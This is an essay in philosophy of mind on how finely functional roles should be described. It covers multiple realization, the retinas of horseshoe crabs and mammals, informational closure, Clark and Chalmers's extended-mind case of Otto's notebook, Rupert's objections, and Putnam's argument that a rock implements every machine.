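Two corkscrews of different colours fail the third condition, because colour doesn't help to open a bottle. The fourth condition rules out cases like the two mechanical watches, but it requires us to compare amounts of difference across two sciences. Aizawa's difficulty therefore still applies, though it matters less in clear cases.

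Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, also warn against inferring multiple realizability just because a description omits detail. If water is H2O, calling it "the stuff that fills the oceans" doesn't give it new realizers. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, they explain that multiple realization is supposed to be incompatible with brain-based theories of the mind, so weak cases aren't enough. By their standard, it is less common than most philosophers think. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* adopts an updated version of their test and concludes that multiple realization is not so rare.

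Weiskopf's best example is lateral inhibition, in which an active cell suppresses the activity of its neighbours. In the eye this exaggerates differences in brightness and so sharpens edges. The eyes of horseshoe crabs and mammals both do it, but very differently:

| | Horseshoe crab | Mammal |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About 1,000 separate light-gathering units | A layered retina with many types of cell |
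| Connections | An almost random tangle of fibres | Highly specific links through horizontal cells |
| Chemical messenger | Histamine | GABA |

Engineers have also built silicon retinas with lateral inhibition. Their electrical responses resemble those of biological retinas, but they contain no chemical messengers.

Shapiro took how widespread lateral inhibition is as a sign that evolution has few ways to build an eye. Weiskopf answers that the constraint is on what the eye must do, which different mechanisms can achieve. This seems right, because the retinas differ in many ways besides the exact strength or timing of their inhibition, so they pass the test that the two mechanical watches fail.

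He also denies that mixing grains is always a mistake, as long as there is a reason for each choice of grain. A neuroscientist who has learned that some cells suppress their neighbours may list several mechanisms that could be responsible and eliminate them one by one. To do this, she needs one coarse function and several finer candidates.

### Only what makes a difference

Putnam had given a reason for leaving physics out of some explanations. In his example, a rigid board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A rigid square peg, slightly less than an inch wide, passes through the square hole but not the round one, because its diagonal is about 1.3 inches. We could also predict this from a description of every particle in the peg and the board, but Putnam calls that a terrible explanation.

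The example suggests changing one detail at a time and leaving a detail out of the description if changing it doesn't affect the result. Replacing wood with steel makes no difference, so the description can omit the material. It has to keep the width, because a peg half an inch wide would fit, and the rigidity, because a soft rubber peg could squeeze through.

Stephen Yablo gave a general version of the idea in 1992, called proportionality. He imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at anything red. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. "It was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, because she would also have pecked at crimson. "It was coloured" is too general, because she would have ignored green. "It was red" is proportional because it includes enough to account for the peck and no unnecessary detail.

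Applied to memory, the rule leaves out any detail that could change without affecting recall, such as the exact strength of the chemical signal that caffeine blocks, but keeps any of Cao's cellular details that turn out to affect recall.

Polger and Shapiro think Putnam's peg example gives little support to multiple realizability. If the explanation concerns real pegs, physical facts such as rigidity matter to it. If it concerns only squares and circles, it is a piece of geometry. They compare the geometric explanation to explaining why a mother can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She can't because 23 isn't divisible by three, whatever the objects are. This criticism of Putnam's larger claims is fair, but it weakens the procedure for choosing a grain less, since that procedure keeps rigidity and discards the difference between wood and steel.

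A more serious difficulty is that a different effect can require different details. Steel and wood are equivalent if we want to know whether the peg will pass, but not if we want to know whether it will float. Polger and Shapiro find a similar shift in an example of Fodor's. Fodor said that economic laws apply to all monetary exchanges, even though payments in coins, notes, cheques and strings of beads have nothing physical in common. He mentioned Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, which in its original form is about people spending worn or clipped coins and hoarding heavier ones. The metal in a coin therefore affects whether someone keeps it, though it makes no difference to whether she has bought a loaf of bread.

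Weiskopf shows how this works in vision. Many animals with lateral inhibition see Mach bands, which are illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. To explain why an animal sees the bands at all, it is enough on the standard account to say that its eye uses lateral inhibition. To explain their exact width and strength, we need the details of that animal's inhibition. So the crab and the cat are alike for one explanation and different for the other. (The standard account may be wrong, since the bands don't seem to appear at sharp edges, where simple models of inhibition predict them. The crab and the cat would still share lateral inhibition.)

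One reply is that functionalists don't choose the effects freely, because a role's clauses already list them. If the clause is "a suitable cue retrieves what the trace stores", the effect is successful retrieval, and functionalists can omit any detail of the mechanism that makes no difference to it. This helps once the clauses are settled, but someone who adds a clause about reaction times will have to keep more of the mechanism. The rule removes surplus detail about how an effect comes about, but it doesn't determine which effects to list.

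Another reply is to choose effects that help explain many systems. Weiskopf's example is the central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm for swimming or digestion. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated many versions of one in the lobster's stomach, and more than 450,000 produced rhythms that met strict criteria based on real lobsters. Another group replaced one living neuron in such a circuit with an electronic one, and the circuit could still produce its rhythm. Biologists use the coarse category "central pattern generator" to explain behaviour in lobsters, lampreys and other animals, whereas the category "things that a feather can knock over" explains almost nothing. The philosopher Robert Rupert similarly asks whether a scientific model of human memory can be extended to a new case. This makes the choice of grain less arbitrary, although a science may have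 successful categories at more than one grain.

### What selection favoured

Evolutionary history might instead determine which effects belong to a role. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. According to Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who developed similar theories in the 1980s and 1990s, its function is to pump because pumping helped our ancestors survive, while the sound was a by-product. A role would then include only the effects for which selection favoured a mechanism.

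William Lycan brought purpose into functionalism, partly to exclude coincidences. Suppose the particles in a pail of water briefly happen to move in a pattern that corresponds to the states of someone's brain. A functionalist who considers only the pattern may have to say that the pail is thinking. Lycan could say that it isn't, because nothing in the pail has the purpose of doing what a part of the brain does.

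If lateral inhibition evolved repeatedly because it sharpens contrast, as Weiskopf suggests, then under the rule sharpening contrast belongs to its role and Mach bands, which are a side effect, do not. For memory, the rule turns some questions about grain into questions about evolution. The shape of the human forgetting curve belongs to the role only if forgetting at that rate helped our ancestors, perhaps by clearing away outdated information. If the curve is just a consequence of how brain tissue works, a machine could lack it and still share the role.

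But selection leaves the grain partly open. A frog has cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, and it snaps at whatever sets them off. These cells helped its ancestors detect such things, and so catch flies, eat and survive. Neander takes the cells' function to be detecting small, dark, moving things, while Millikan's account of the same history favours "detecting food", because only food explains why the snapping was useful. A machine that detects small, dark, moving things but never eats would share the role on Neander's description but not on Millikan's. The history might also add a lot of detail to the role. Polger and Shapiro argue that a complete story about how pain evolved in some lineage would almost unavoidably mention the animals' physical structure, which would narrow the range of possible realisers.

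Trained networks have no evolutionary history, but training is somewhat like selection. A connection in a language model has its strength because adjusting it that way reduced errors in predicting text. Unlike natural selection, ordinary training adjusts one network rather than choosing among many that reproduce. Millikan allows learning as well as evolution to give things functions, so a theory like hers could plausibly extend to training. A mechanism that holds information from earlier in a text would then have the function of improving predictions. Human memory helped people find food, avoid danger and keep track of one another. The two functions match if we describe both as "keeping information for later use" but differ if we include what the information is used for, so it's unclear whether the network's function is the same as ours.

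The networks that add numbers on a circle raise the same difficulty. Training rewarded them for correct answers, so we might say that their function is just to add. But training preserved the circles because they helped produce those answers, so we could equally include the circles in the function.

Accidental duplicates present a stranger problem. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. No selection has shaped Swampman's brain, so on this rule nothing in it has the function of remembering. Millikan accepts this conclusion. Her defenders can add that biology has many historical categories and needn't accommodate creatures that will never exist. But Swampman could learn a list of words tomorrow and repeat it the next day, and every cause and effect involved would be the same as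 in Davidson. If a role is a pattern of causes and effects, Swampman shares it at any grain. A requirement about history therefore adds a different kind of condition to the role rather than describing it in finer detail.

Evolutionary history can still be useful if we use it only to set the benchmark. We can ask which effects natural selection favoured in human memory, include those in the role, and then require only that a candidate play that role now. Swampman would have memory, and so might a network, however it came about. A pail of water that matched the pattern for an instant would still fail if the role included responding to later cues.

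Miłkowski points out that how we describe a present ability depends on our interests. Using the history to choose among present abilities reduces that dependence but doesn't remove it, as the frog example shows.

### A description that predicts its own future

The last rule uses neither history nor biological classification. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) examines when a large-scale process runs independently of its small-scale details, as software does. When a computer carries out the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, whatever the individual electrons are doing.

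Imagine a small machine that either holds a record or doesn't, and is either warm or cool. It therefore has four detailed states. At each tick of a clock it moves to a new state, with these chances:

| State now | Chance of holding a record next | Chance of being warm next |
|---|---|---|
| Record, cool | 90% | 60% |
| Record, warm | 90% | 80% |
| No record, cool | 20% | 20% |
| No record, warm | 20% | 40% |

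Suppose we describe only whether the machine holds a record. If it does, the chance that it will hold one at the next tick is 90 per cent, and learning the temperature wouldn't improve our prediction. The coarse description predicts its own future as well as the full one does, which Rosas and colleagues call informational closure. A description of only the temperature isn't closed. A cool machine has a 60 per cent chance of being warm next if it holds a record and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, so knowing whether it holds one would improve our prediction.

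In general, if X is the detailed description and Z the coarse one, Z is informationally closed when

**I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).**

Here, *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The equation means that once we know the coarse past, knowing the detailed past does not further reduce our uncertainty about the coarse future.

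According to *Emergence* (2025), causal closure means that someone can control the system at the large scale without knowing the details below. For example, we can control whether our machine will hold a record later just by giving it a record or taking one away. Rosas and colleagues define causal closure precisely by comparing the set of distinctions in the detailed past that matter to the coarse future with the set that the coarse past supplies by itself. They prove that the two sets are the same exactly when the description is informationally closed, so a test of prediction is also a test of control. This holds only if X includes everything relevant. If there is an unmeasured cause, closure means only that the coarse description gives the best available prediction.

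An advantage of this rule is that we can find out whether a detail matters by measuring what happens next. If heat damaged our machine's records, so that a warm record survived only 70 per cent of the time, the description "record or no record" would no longer be closed, and we would have to add the temperature back.

Rosas and colleagues apply this to memory with a Hopfield network, a simple model in which each unit is on (+1) or off (−1) and the connections store patterns. In a network with four units and one stored pattern, (+1, +1, −1, −1), the overlap between the network's state and the pattern is found by multiplying each unit's value by the pattern's value for that unit and averaging the four products. If only the third unit is wrong, the state is (+1, +1, +1, −1) and the overlap is (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The overlap is also 0.5 if any other single unit is wrong instead.

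At the next step, each unit takes the stored pattern's value with probability (1 + tanh(βz))/2, where z is the overlap and β is larger when the network is less random. For z = 0.5 and β = 2, this is about 88 per cent. The chance that all four units are right is 0.88⁴, or about 60 per cent, whichever unit was wrong before. We can therefore predict the next overlap from the current one, without knowing the state of each unit. With several stored patterns, we need one overlap for each, but still not the individual states. Retrieval in this model happens at the level of patterns, which is where a psychologist would want to describe it.

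However, one system can have several closed descriptions. The record machine has three: the full list of four states, "record or no record", and the useless description that puts all four states in one group. In a richer example from Rosas and colleagues, a walker moves at random around a network of tightly connected communities. The walker's exact position, its community and the size of its community are progressively coarser descriptions, and all three are closed. Pure noise is also closed, since nothing helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues remove such trivial cases by comparing the simplest machines that could generate each description's behaviour, but many levels may remain.

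A sensible reply is to start with the variables the role mentions and add detail only until the description is closed. If the role of memory concerns whether a system holds a record, we start with that variable. For the record machine, this leaves exactly one answer. But someone still has to choose the starting variables, as with the pegs, and choosing "record or no record" assumes that losing part of a record doesn't matter.

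The answer describes a single machine, so comparing two takes a further step. Two systems might both have closed descriptions in terms of records, yet one might keep its records for years and the other for seconds. They match fully only if the same transitions occur with the same probabilities. This standard is much stricter than most clauses in a role, and a researcher would have to decide how much difference to tolerate. The approach would also be hard to apply to a brain. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the necessary machines from data is difficult for large systems, and a coarse description of a brain may only be close to closed. They add that their theory doesn't make every process independent of its material, since some large-scale processes may need particular kinds of small-scale ones.

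A closed description also includes only the facts that matter to its own variables. Chandaria and colleagues note that proponents of electromagnetic field theories of consciousness object to descriptions that leave out the electromagnetic nature of the brain's interactions. A proponent could agree that the omitted facts don't help predict recall and still think they matter to experience.

### What a realiser can reveal about the role

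All these rules are easier to apply when we already know roughly what the role is. Often we don't, and the realiser can help us find out. McGrath and Russin compare cognitive scientists to someone trying to learn the rules of chess by watching. A pawn can be a piece of plastic, a coconut or an image on a screen, so no physical feature makes something a pawn. But the observer may notice that the pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, and guess correctly that they move the same way.

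The size and shape are evidence about the role but not part of it. Fodor and others had argued that because minds don't depend on particular brains, psychologists needn't study brains. McGrath and Russin accept the premise but reject the inference. They find the same inference in Bechtel and Mundale, who argue that if mental states were multiply realizable, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology. Since neuroscience is relevant, Bechtel and Mundale conclude that mental states aren't multiply realizable. The history of brain mapping strongly supports the premise that neuroscience is relevant, but the argument is still unsound if its first premise is false.

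Bechtel and Mundale's own best example fits McGrath and Russin's view. In the early 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used the effects of brain damage in monkeys to distinguish a pathway for what an object is from one for where it is. Bechtel and Mundale doubt that anyone would have proposed this division from behaviour alone. Researchers later found many links between the pathways, so the division is less sharp than it first seemed. Still, psychologists learned something about the functional role of sight from monkey brains, whether or not other materials could fill that role.

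Neural networks can provide the same kind of evidence. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a network that handled language well might just implement the symbolic rules psychologists already described, so they would learn nothing from it. But psychologists have described most capacities less completely than the rules of chess. If a network succeeds at language by combining words into larger structures, researchers can examine how it does so and may find that they need to revise their idea of such structures, which may make the role finer or coarser.

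This evidence can mislead if it comes from a single realiser. Someone who had seen only one chess set might conclude that a pawn has to be short. Comparing several sets would correct that mistake, and comparing several animals and machines can correct similar mistakes about a mental faculty. The comparison is also a good way to find details that do not vary among humans, such as having neurons.

### Three retinas

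Horseshoe crab retinas, mammalian retinas and silicon retinas all use lateral inhibition. The rule used to fix the grain determines whether they share a functional role.

| Rule | Do the three retinas share a role? |
|---|---|
| Equal detail | Yes, if we describe both function and mechanism as units that suppress their neighbours. No, if we include timing in the function and materials in the mechanism. |
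| What makes a difference | Yes, for explaining why edges become sharper. No, for explaining exactly how much sharper. |
| What selection favoured | Yes for the crab and the mammal, if sharper contrast helped the ancestors of both. For the chip, only if an engineer's purpose counts as well. |
| A closed description | Only if the same variables predict their own future in all three, with similar probabilities. |

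Requiring a closed description is the most demanding rule here. In the crab, the cells that inhibit their neighbours also inhibit themselves, whereas the horizontal cells of mammals do not inhibit themselves. A description that mentions only the inhibition of neighbours might therefore predict the mammal's next response well and the crab's badly. It would then be too coarse for the crab, even though it captures what the two eyes have in common.

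Whether that matters depends on the effect we want to explain. If self-inhibition changes only how quickly a response fades, someone explaining why edges look sharper can leave it out and group the three retinas together. If it changes which edges the crab can detect, it belongs in the description, and the crab's retina may no longer match the other two. An experimenter could check by blocking the self-inhibition and showing the crab's eye the same edges again.

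## Human memory compared with a notebook

Much of the argument over how finely to describe memory has been about a man called Otto and his notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced him in a 1998 paper arguing that a mind can extend beyond the head. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down anything he wants to remember. When he decides to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and sets off for 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook plays the role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, and that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

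Inga's memory is an uncontroversial case with which we can compare others. Otto's notebook matches it at a coarse grain, since the notebook stores information, gives it back when he needs it and guides what he does. Clark adds three conditions, which Wadham discusses in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*. Otto must always carry the notebook and usually consult it, trust its contents more or less automatically, and be able to find it easily. Most ordinary reading doesn't meet these conditions. Clark and Chalmers also rely on the principle that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened inside their head, we should count it when it happens outside. This became known as the parity principle.

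The conditions may still count too much as belief. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, points out that a telephone directory could meet them, and Otto would then have a belief about the phone number of every person listed. Clark and Chalmers considered also requiring Otto to have consciously endorsed the information in the past. This would exclude the directory, but they were unsure about it because people acquire many ordinary beliefs without noticing.

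### The generation effect

Robert Rupert's main objection comes from experimental psychology. One of his examples is the generation effect, which is that people remember items better when they produced them themselves. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave 24 students 100 cards each. One group read pairs of words aloud, such as "rapid" and "fast". The other group saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to supply the second word using a rule such as "synonym" or "rhyme". The rule and the letter nearly always led to the intended word, so both groups said almost the same words. The students then had to pick the second word of each pair from a set of three. Those who had generated the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their answers.

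In another of their experiments, students learned 66 rhyming pairs over five rounds, generating some of the words and reading others. Given the first word of a pair, they recalled the second 68 per cent of the time if they had generated it and 61 per cent if they had read it. This gap may exaggerate the effect, because Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found evidence that when the same people do both tasks, other factors inflate the difference, such as paying more attention to one set of words. But the advantage also appeared in the experiment with 100 cards, which used separate groups, so the effect isn't just a product of that design.

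Rupert cites a weaker experiment from 1969, in which people remembered the pair "cow" and "ball" better if they had made up a sentence connecting the words than if they had read one. Slamecka and Graf mention that this advantage disappeared when other researchers refined the method in 1974. Slamecka and Graf's own results can support Rupert's argument instead.

A student who writes all the pairs in a notebook and can consult it during the test can look up each answer, whether or not she thought of the word herself. If the notebook were very untidy, she might find the words she had thought of herself more quickly, but she could prevent that by writing all the pairs on one page.

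### Interference from old associations

Learning one thing can also make it harder to learn another. In a common type of experiment, people memorise a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and John's wife is now Mary. People learn the new list much more slowly than the old one, or than a list of entirely new names, because "John" still makes them think of Sally.

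Someone who writes down both lists has no such trouble. She turns to the second list, finds John and reads "Mary". She doesn't need repeated practice, and her results don't gradually get worse. She might lose the notebook, but Rupert sees no reason to expect people to lose lists at the same rate as they forget them.

The generation effect is an advantage, so it can't be dismissed as a malfunction that is no part of what memory is for, as interference might be. The ability to follow a conversation can't be dismissed this way either. People usually keep track of a long discussion without any external aid, whereas someone who had to write it all down and leaf back through the pages before replying would ruin it.

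Rupert allows that someone might build an external store with effects like these, such as an electronic notebook programmed to delay showing Mary's name to anyone who had previously entered Sally's. But its designer could just as easily remove the delay, while people can't choose to learn without interference. Rupert concludes that the notebook and human memory need different explanations.

### Rupert's dilemma

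Clark and Chalmers suggested that using "belief" broadly enough to cover Otto as well as Inga would pick out something closer to a natural kind and be more useful in explanation. Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, takes natural kinds to be the kinds that successful sciences use in causal explanations. He argues that if we describe memory finely enough to include the generation effect and interference, we shouldn't expect to find it outside the head, but if we describe it coarsely enough to include the notebook, "memory" is only a convenient label and not a scientific kind.

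To show how little the coarse description explains, Rupert imagines a man who lives in a library. He has access to everything in its books, so in a very broad sense he might "remember" it all. But most people could answer the same questions given enough time to look things up. The man differs from someone who has memorised the books in how he gets at the information, and the coarse description leaves that out.

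Rupert compares "memory" to "Bell Labs research", a useful phrase for everything invented at one company's laboratories, even though the inventions have no deep similarity. He also recalls a 2011 conference on memory in York where, as far as he could tell, none of the hundreds of scientists presented work on memory in general. He offers this only as an anecdote, and it is weak evidence because specialists in any field tend to study particular cases.

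His view of human memory seems to have changed between the two papers. In 2004 he argued that our various memory systems have a good deal in common, including mathematical patterns of learning and forgetting. By 2013 he thought they might differ from one another as much as they differ from systems unrelated to memory. The notebook doesn't match human memory on either view, but the later view also gives reason to doubt that humans have a single memory faculty to compare it with.

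Describing a faculty in fine detail doesn't have to restrict it to human tissue. In Rupert's example, people locate sounds partly by using the distance between their ears, and a robot could use the distance between two microphones. In *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, Wheeler (2015) argues that some finely described kinds also extend outside the head. He starts from William Bechtel's proposal that people do logic and mathematics by using brain networks together with external symbols, such as written equations. A well-known theory in cognitive science holds that a system can think if it manipulates structured symbols according to rules. Wheeler says that if this theory is right about mathematics, the equations on the page are part of the thinking. Bechtel himself seems to think that only the part inside the skin is cognitive. Wheeler's argument is still a reasonable challenge to the claim that finely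 described kinds are never found outside the head, but it doesn't show that Otto's notebook matches human memory.

### Adjusting and extending a model

Rupert proposes a test for whether a category is a scientific kind or just a convenient label. Scientists start with a model of a clear case, then try to extend it to related cases by adding a term or changing a value. The cases belong to one kind if this works, and to different kinds if the related cases need a model with different parts that interact in different ways.

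Forgetting provides a simple illustration. Suppose the proportion of a list that someone can recall after t days is

**R = a × t⁻ᵇ**

where a is the proportion they recall after one day and b determines how quickly they forget. With some invented values, the model gives these results:

| | a | b | After 1 day | After 10 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 0.8 | 0.3 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
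| Slow forgetter | 0.8 | 0.1 | 80% | 64% | 50% |
| Complete notebook | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reducing b extends the model to the slow forgetter. Setting b to zero makes the formula fit the notebook, but only by removing forgetting. If the model also included competition between Sally and Mary, we would have to remove that too. Soon the model would include only a record and a way to find it. Luria's subject, who remembered lists for years, would also need a value of b close to zero, but much of the rest of a model of human memory would probably still apply to him. We therefore have to compare the parts of the models and how they interact, as Rupert intends, as well as check whether one formula fits both sets of results.

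Rupert's test also helps with a case that philosophers have used against Rupert. Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, imagines a person who stores and retrieves information normally but shows no generation effect. Wheeler is surely right that psychologists would say this person has a memory. He infers that the generation effect isn't essential to memory, and that psychologists must already have a coarser notion of memory that could include the notebook. Rupert replies that a notion can be useful for organising research without naming a scientific kind. He could add that this person's memory might fit the usual model with one part removed, in which case she would pass his test and the notebook would not.

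Rupert accepts that if Martians behaved as we do but had very different mechanisms, and our models couldn't be adjusted to cover them, they would not have memories in the scientific sense. It might still be useful to say that they remembered things. This claim concerns only memory, so it needn't conflict with Block's view that Martians with a different psychology could think.

One weakness of the test is that its result depends on the model we start with. A very simple model of storage and retrieval applies to almost anything, while a detailed model of interference applies to much less. Rupert can answer that we should start with the models that best explain human behaviour. This is sensible, but he doesn't say how much two models must overlap, so intermediate cases will remain hard to decide.

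### An unused calendar program

Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that Martians create a problem for functionalism itself. His argument, in outline, is as follows:

1. Martians could have mental states even if their pains faded differently from ours, they learned at different rates, and their memory and perception interacted in different ways.
2. Functionalists must therefore describe mental roles coarsely enough to include such Martians.
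3. If a Martian's head contained a program for calculating dates in the Mayan calendar, that program would be part of its mind, even if the Martian had never used it.
4. A program's location makes no difference to whether it is part of a mind.
5. So if your desktop computer contains a program that does this, it is part of your mind, even if you have never used it or heard of it.

Clark could avoid this absurd conclusion by giving up either the Martian example or the parity principle, but his case for Otto seems to need both. Sprevak blames functionalism itself. Functionalists want to include the Martians, which requires describing roles coarsely, but then they have to accept the calendar program too. He suggests there may be no systematic account of the mental that fits our intuitions.

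### Integration with other states

Wheeler rejects the claim that the program inside the Martian's head would be part of its mind. On a desktop computer, the program is isolated from your beliefs, desires and plans, and you would have to find it and learn how to use it. If a program in a Martian's head were equally isolated, it wouldn't be part of the Martian's mind either. Not everything inside a head is mental. Wheeler mentions the glial cells that hold neurons in place and supply them with nutrients. (Some, such as the astrocytes that Cao discusses, do more than this, but holding a neuron in place is still not thinking.)

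This is a good answer because functional roles were always supposed to include interactions with other states. A program without such interactions doesn't share a role with anything in Inga's memory, however coarsely we describe the role.

Integration can't require actual use, though. Inga may not have thought about a poem since she learned it at school, but she still remembers it if a suitable cue would bring it to mind. Sprevak could therefore change his example so that the Martian has never used its program but would immediately know the date if it wondered about it. The program would then much more plausibly belong to the Martian's mind. But the desktop program would no longer be equivalent, because wondering about a date wouldn't make the answer occur to you. If someone connected the computer to your brain so that the answer did occur to you, calling the program part of your mind would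 seem much less absurd.

Rupert also requires a form of integration. He thinks a state is cognitive if it belongs to one of the lasting mechanisms that work in various combinations to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Taken literally, this might include the sun, which contributes to almost everything we do, but Rupert replies that successful models of thinking treat the sun as a background condition. He accepts that one could describe Otto's case so that the notebook was part of Otto's lasting system, but he doubts that many real people are like that. His objection is therefore mainly to the claim that human minds commonly extend into the world, and it leaves open what an unusual notebook, or a machine, might do.

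### What makes a state mental and what makes it a belief

In *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* (2020), Nicholas Shea argues that the possibility of Martian minds does not show that human mental states must be defined by coarse functional roles. He separates what makes a state psychological at all from what makes it a particular kind of state, such as a human belief. An account of human belief can include fine details, such as its connections with consciousness and deliberate judgement. Martians would lack states with exactly those connections, but they could still have psychological states that were connected with one another differently.

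Otto's notes may then be neither human nor Martian mental states. They may lack the connections with his other states needed to count as human beliefs, and they have no connections with any Martian's states. A functionalist can therefore exclude them without denying that Martians have minds.

The drawback is that a Martian who expects rain might not have a belief in quite the sense that we do. That seems acceptable if "belief" can also have a broader everyday meaning. It is harder to say how closely a group of states must interact to count as psychological. Given Shea's distinction, functionalists no longer have to describe human memory coarsely, but they still need to choose a grain for their general account of mental states.

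### One missing feature or many

Clark's defence of Otto and much of Sprevak's argument rely on imagining creatures that differ from humans in one respect but still remember. If someone objects that people don't read their memories with their eyes, Clark can imagine a creature that does. He can answer the objection that a notebook is detachable by imagining a creature with detachable parts in its brain. Sprevak applies the same method to Clark's conditions for memory. For example, a Martian might check every memory for plausibility before accepting it, so automatic trust isn't necessary for remembering.

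Wadham thinks this method is a mistake. Suppose he claims that his drumstick is a pen. You object that it can't write, and he replies that neither can a pen that has run out of ink. You object that it doesn't look like a pen, and he points to a pen that doesn't look like one either. Even if he could answer every objection this way, the drumstick would still not be a pen, because it lacks too many of a pen's usual features at once.

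Common-sense functionalists such as Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson already allow a system to lack some of the features, as Lewis did when he required only most of the clauses to hold. If a system needs four features out of six, six Martians could each lack a different one and all qualify, but a notebook that lacked three would not. Clark therefore needs to show that Otto has enough of the features together, which he can't do by imagining Martians who each lack one.

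Clark might reply that he was only refuting opponents who treated particular features as necessary. Wadham answers that these opponents can instead claim that some combination of features is necessary. Clark has not shown that Otto has every such combination.

Wadham lists several ways in which Otto's notes might differ from ordinary beliefs. Beliefs usually respond to evidence, and we usually can't choose them at will. Inga could also still access her beliefs if someone blinded her, while Otto could no longer read his notes. Rupert adds that "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach" sounds wrong to most people. These differences don't prove that Otto lacks beliefs, because there is no commonsense rule for how many of these features a belief needs. But they show that Clark can't simply assume that the commonsense concept of belief is coarse-grained enough to include Otto's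 notes.

### Checking another mechanism

Anyone assessing another candidate for memory should first name the benchmark. The notebook compares well with Inga's ability to find a museum, but badly with students' ability to learn pairs of words. "Human memory" could refer to either ability, so a benchmark such as "healthy adults' recall of word pairs after one day" is much clearer. A researcher studying another faculty or species would need a different benchmark.

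Clark would prefer to take coarse roles from common sense, without a human benchmark. Rupert objects that we could describe infinitely many coarse roles, and that we probably pick out the ones we do because they are familiar from our own minds. If he is right, a description of memory that never mentions people may still be based on them. It is better to state the benchmark, because others can then ask whether people were the right choice.

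Memory and the notebook can also be compared on integration, meaning what else changes when a record changes. Suppose Inga learns that the museum has moved across the city. She will probably also change her plan to have lunch nearby and allow more time for the journey. Otto can cross out the old address, but a note on another page about lunch on 54th Street will stay the same until he reads it and notices the problem. Inga may overlook something too, so the notebook doesn't have to be perfect to match her. The comparison depends on how often and how widely a change in one record affects the rest.

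The language agents in Smallville keep their memories in a text file, much as Otto keeps his in a notebook. An experimenter could change the day of the Valentine's party in one agent's file, without telling the agent, and see whether its invitations, plans for the week and answers to other characters all change too.

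## Testing for a shared role by intervention

A simple intervention is to change the day of a party in an agent's memory file and watch what else changes. Researchers can do the same with the activations inside a neural network. To compare the results with a functional role, they need a translation between the network's states and the states that the role describes, but a loose enough translation makes anything match.

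### Rocks and walls that run programs

Putnam, who did much to establish functionalism, turned this point against it in 1988. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument, which compares an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 with a machine that only alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can therefore label every state the rock passes through in the first minute "A", those in the second "B", those in the third "A", and so on. Under these labels the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. The method works for any machine without inputs, because we choose the labels to fit whatever the rock does.

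John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Shagrir points out in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that such claims imply that a rock and a human being have the same functional organisation. Unlike the Bolivian economy in Block's example, which the sheikh had to rearrange, the rock doesn't have to be changed.

### Chalmers's conditions

Chalmers replies that the rock only goes through the right sequence once. To run a program, a system must also be able to go through the right states in other circumstances. If state C leads to D in the machine's table, some state of the rock must correspond to C, and it must be one that would lead to a state corresponding to D, even if the machine never enters C. The transitions that do occur must also be reliable, but a slight change in the rock's surroundings at 12:03 might have put it in a state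 with no label. Philosophers call claims about what would have happened counterfactuals.

Counterfactuals alone don't solve the problem. Chalmers shows that a system can satisfy all the counterfactuals for any machine without inputs if it has a clock that reliably goes through a series of states and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. For machines with inputs, adding a record of every input so far is enough. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another does a long calculation to check whether the number is prime, then prints 0 anyway. If we attach a dial and an input record to the first machine, it satisfies all the counterfactuals for the second. If satisfying the counterfactuals were sufficient, any two systems with the same inputs and outputs could share a functional organisation, and functionalism would amount to little more than behaviourism.

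Chalmers therefore also requires structured states. He describes a machine's state as a list of parts, such as a drinks machine's record of money paid and its record of cans left. Each part must correspond to a separate physical region, and the system must respond correctly to every combination of parts, including combinations that never occur. A single list of past inputs can't satisfy this requirement. A false match is still possible if every part copies the contents of every other part at each step, but a system with three parts would then triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks even this system shouldn't count, but leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

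*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, on which any open system goes through the states of one particular run of a program over a limited time. Chalmers can accept this, since he objects that one run isn't enough. The dispute is harder to settle for consciousness. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's puzzle about blocking a connection in a part of a system that is currently inactive. This changes some of the counterfactuals, but it is hard to believe it changes what the system is experiencing. Memory doesn't raise the same difficulty, because whether Inga remembers an address depends on what she would recall if asked.

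### Causal abstraction

A newer account applies the same idea to neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build it from four elements:

1. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one, which gives its value from the values of other variables. Both the network and the simpler algorithm that might describe it are causal models.
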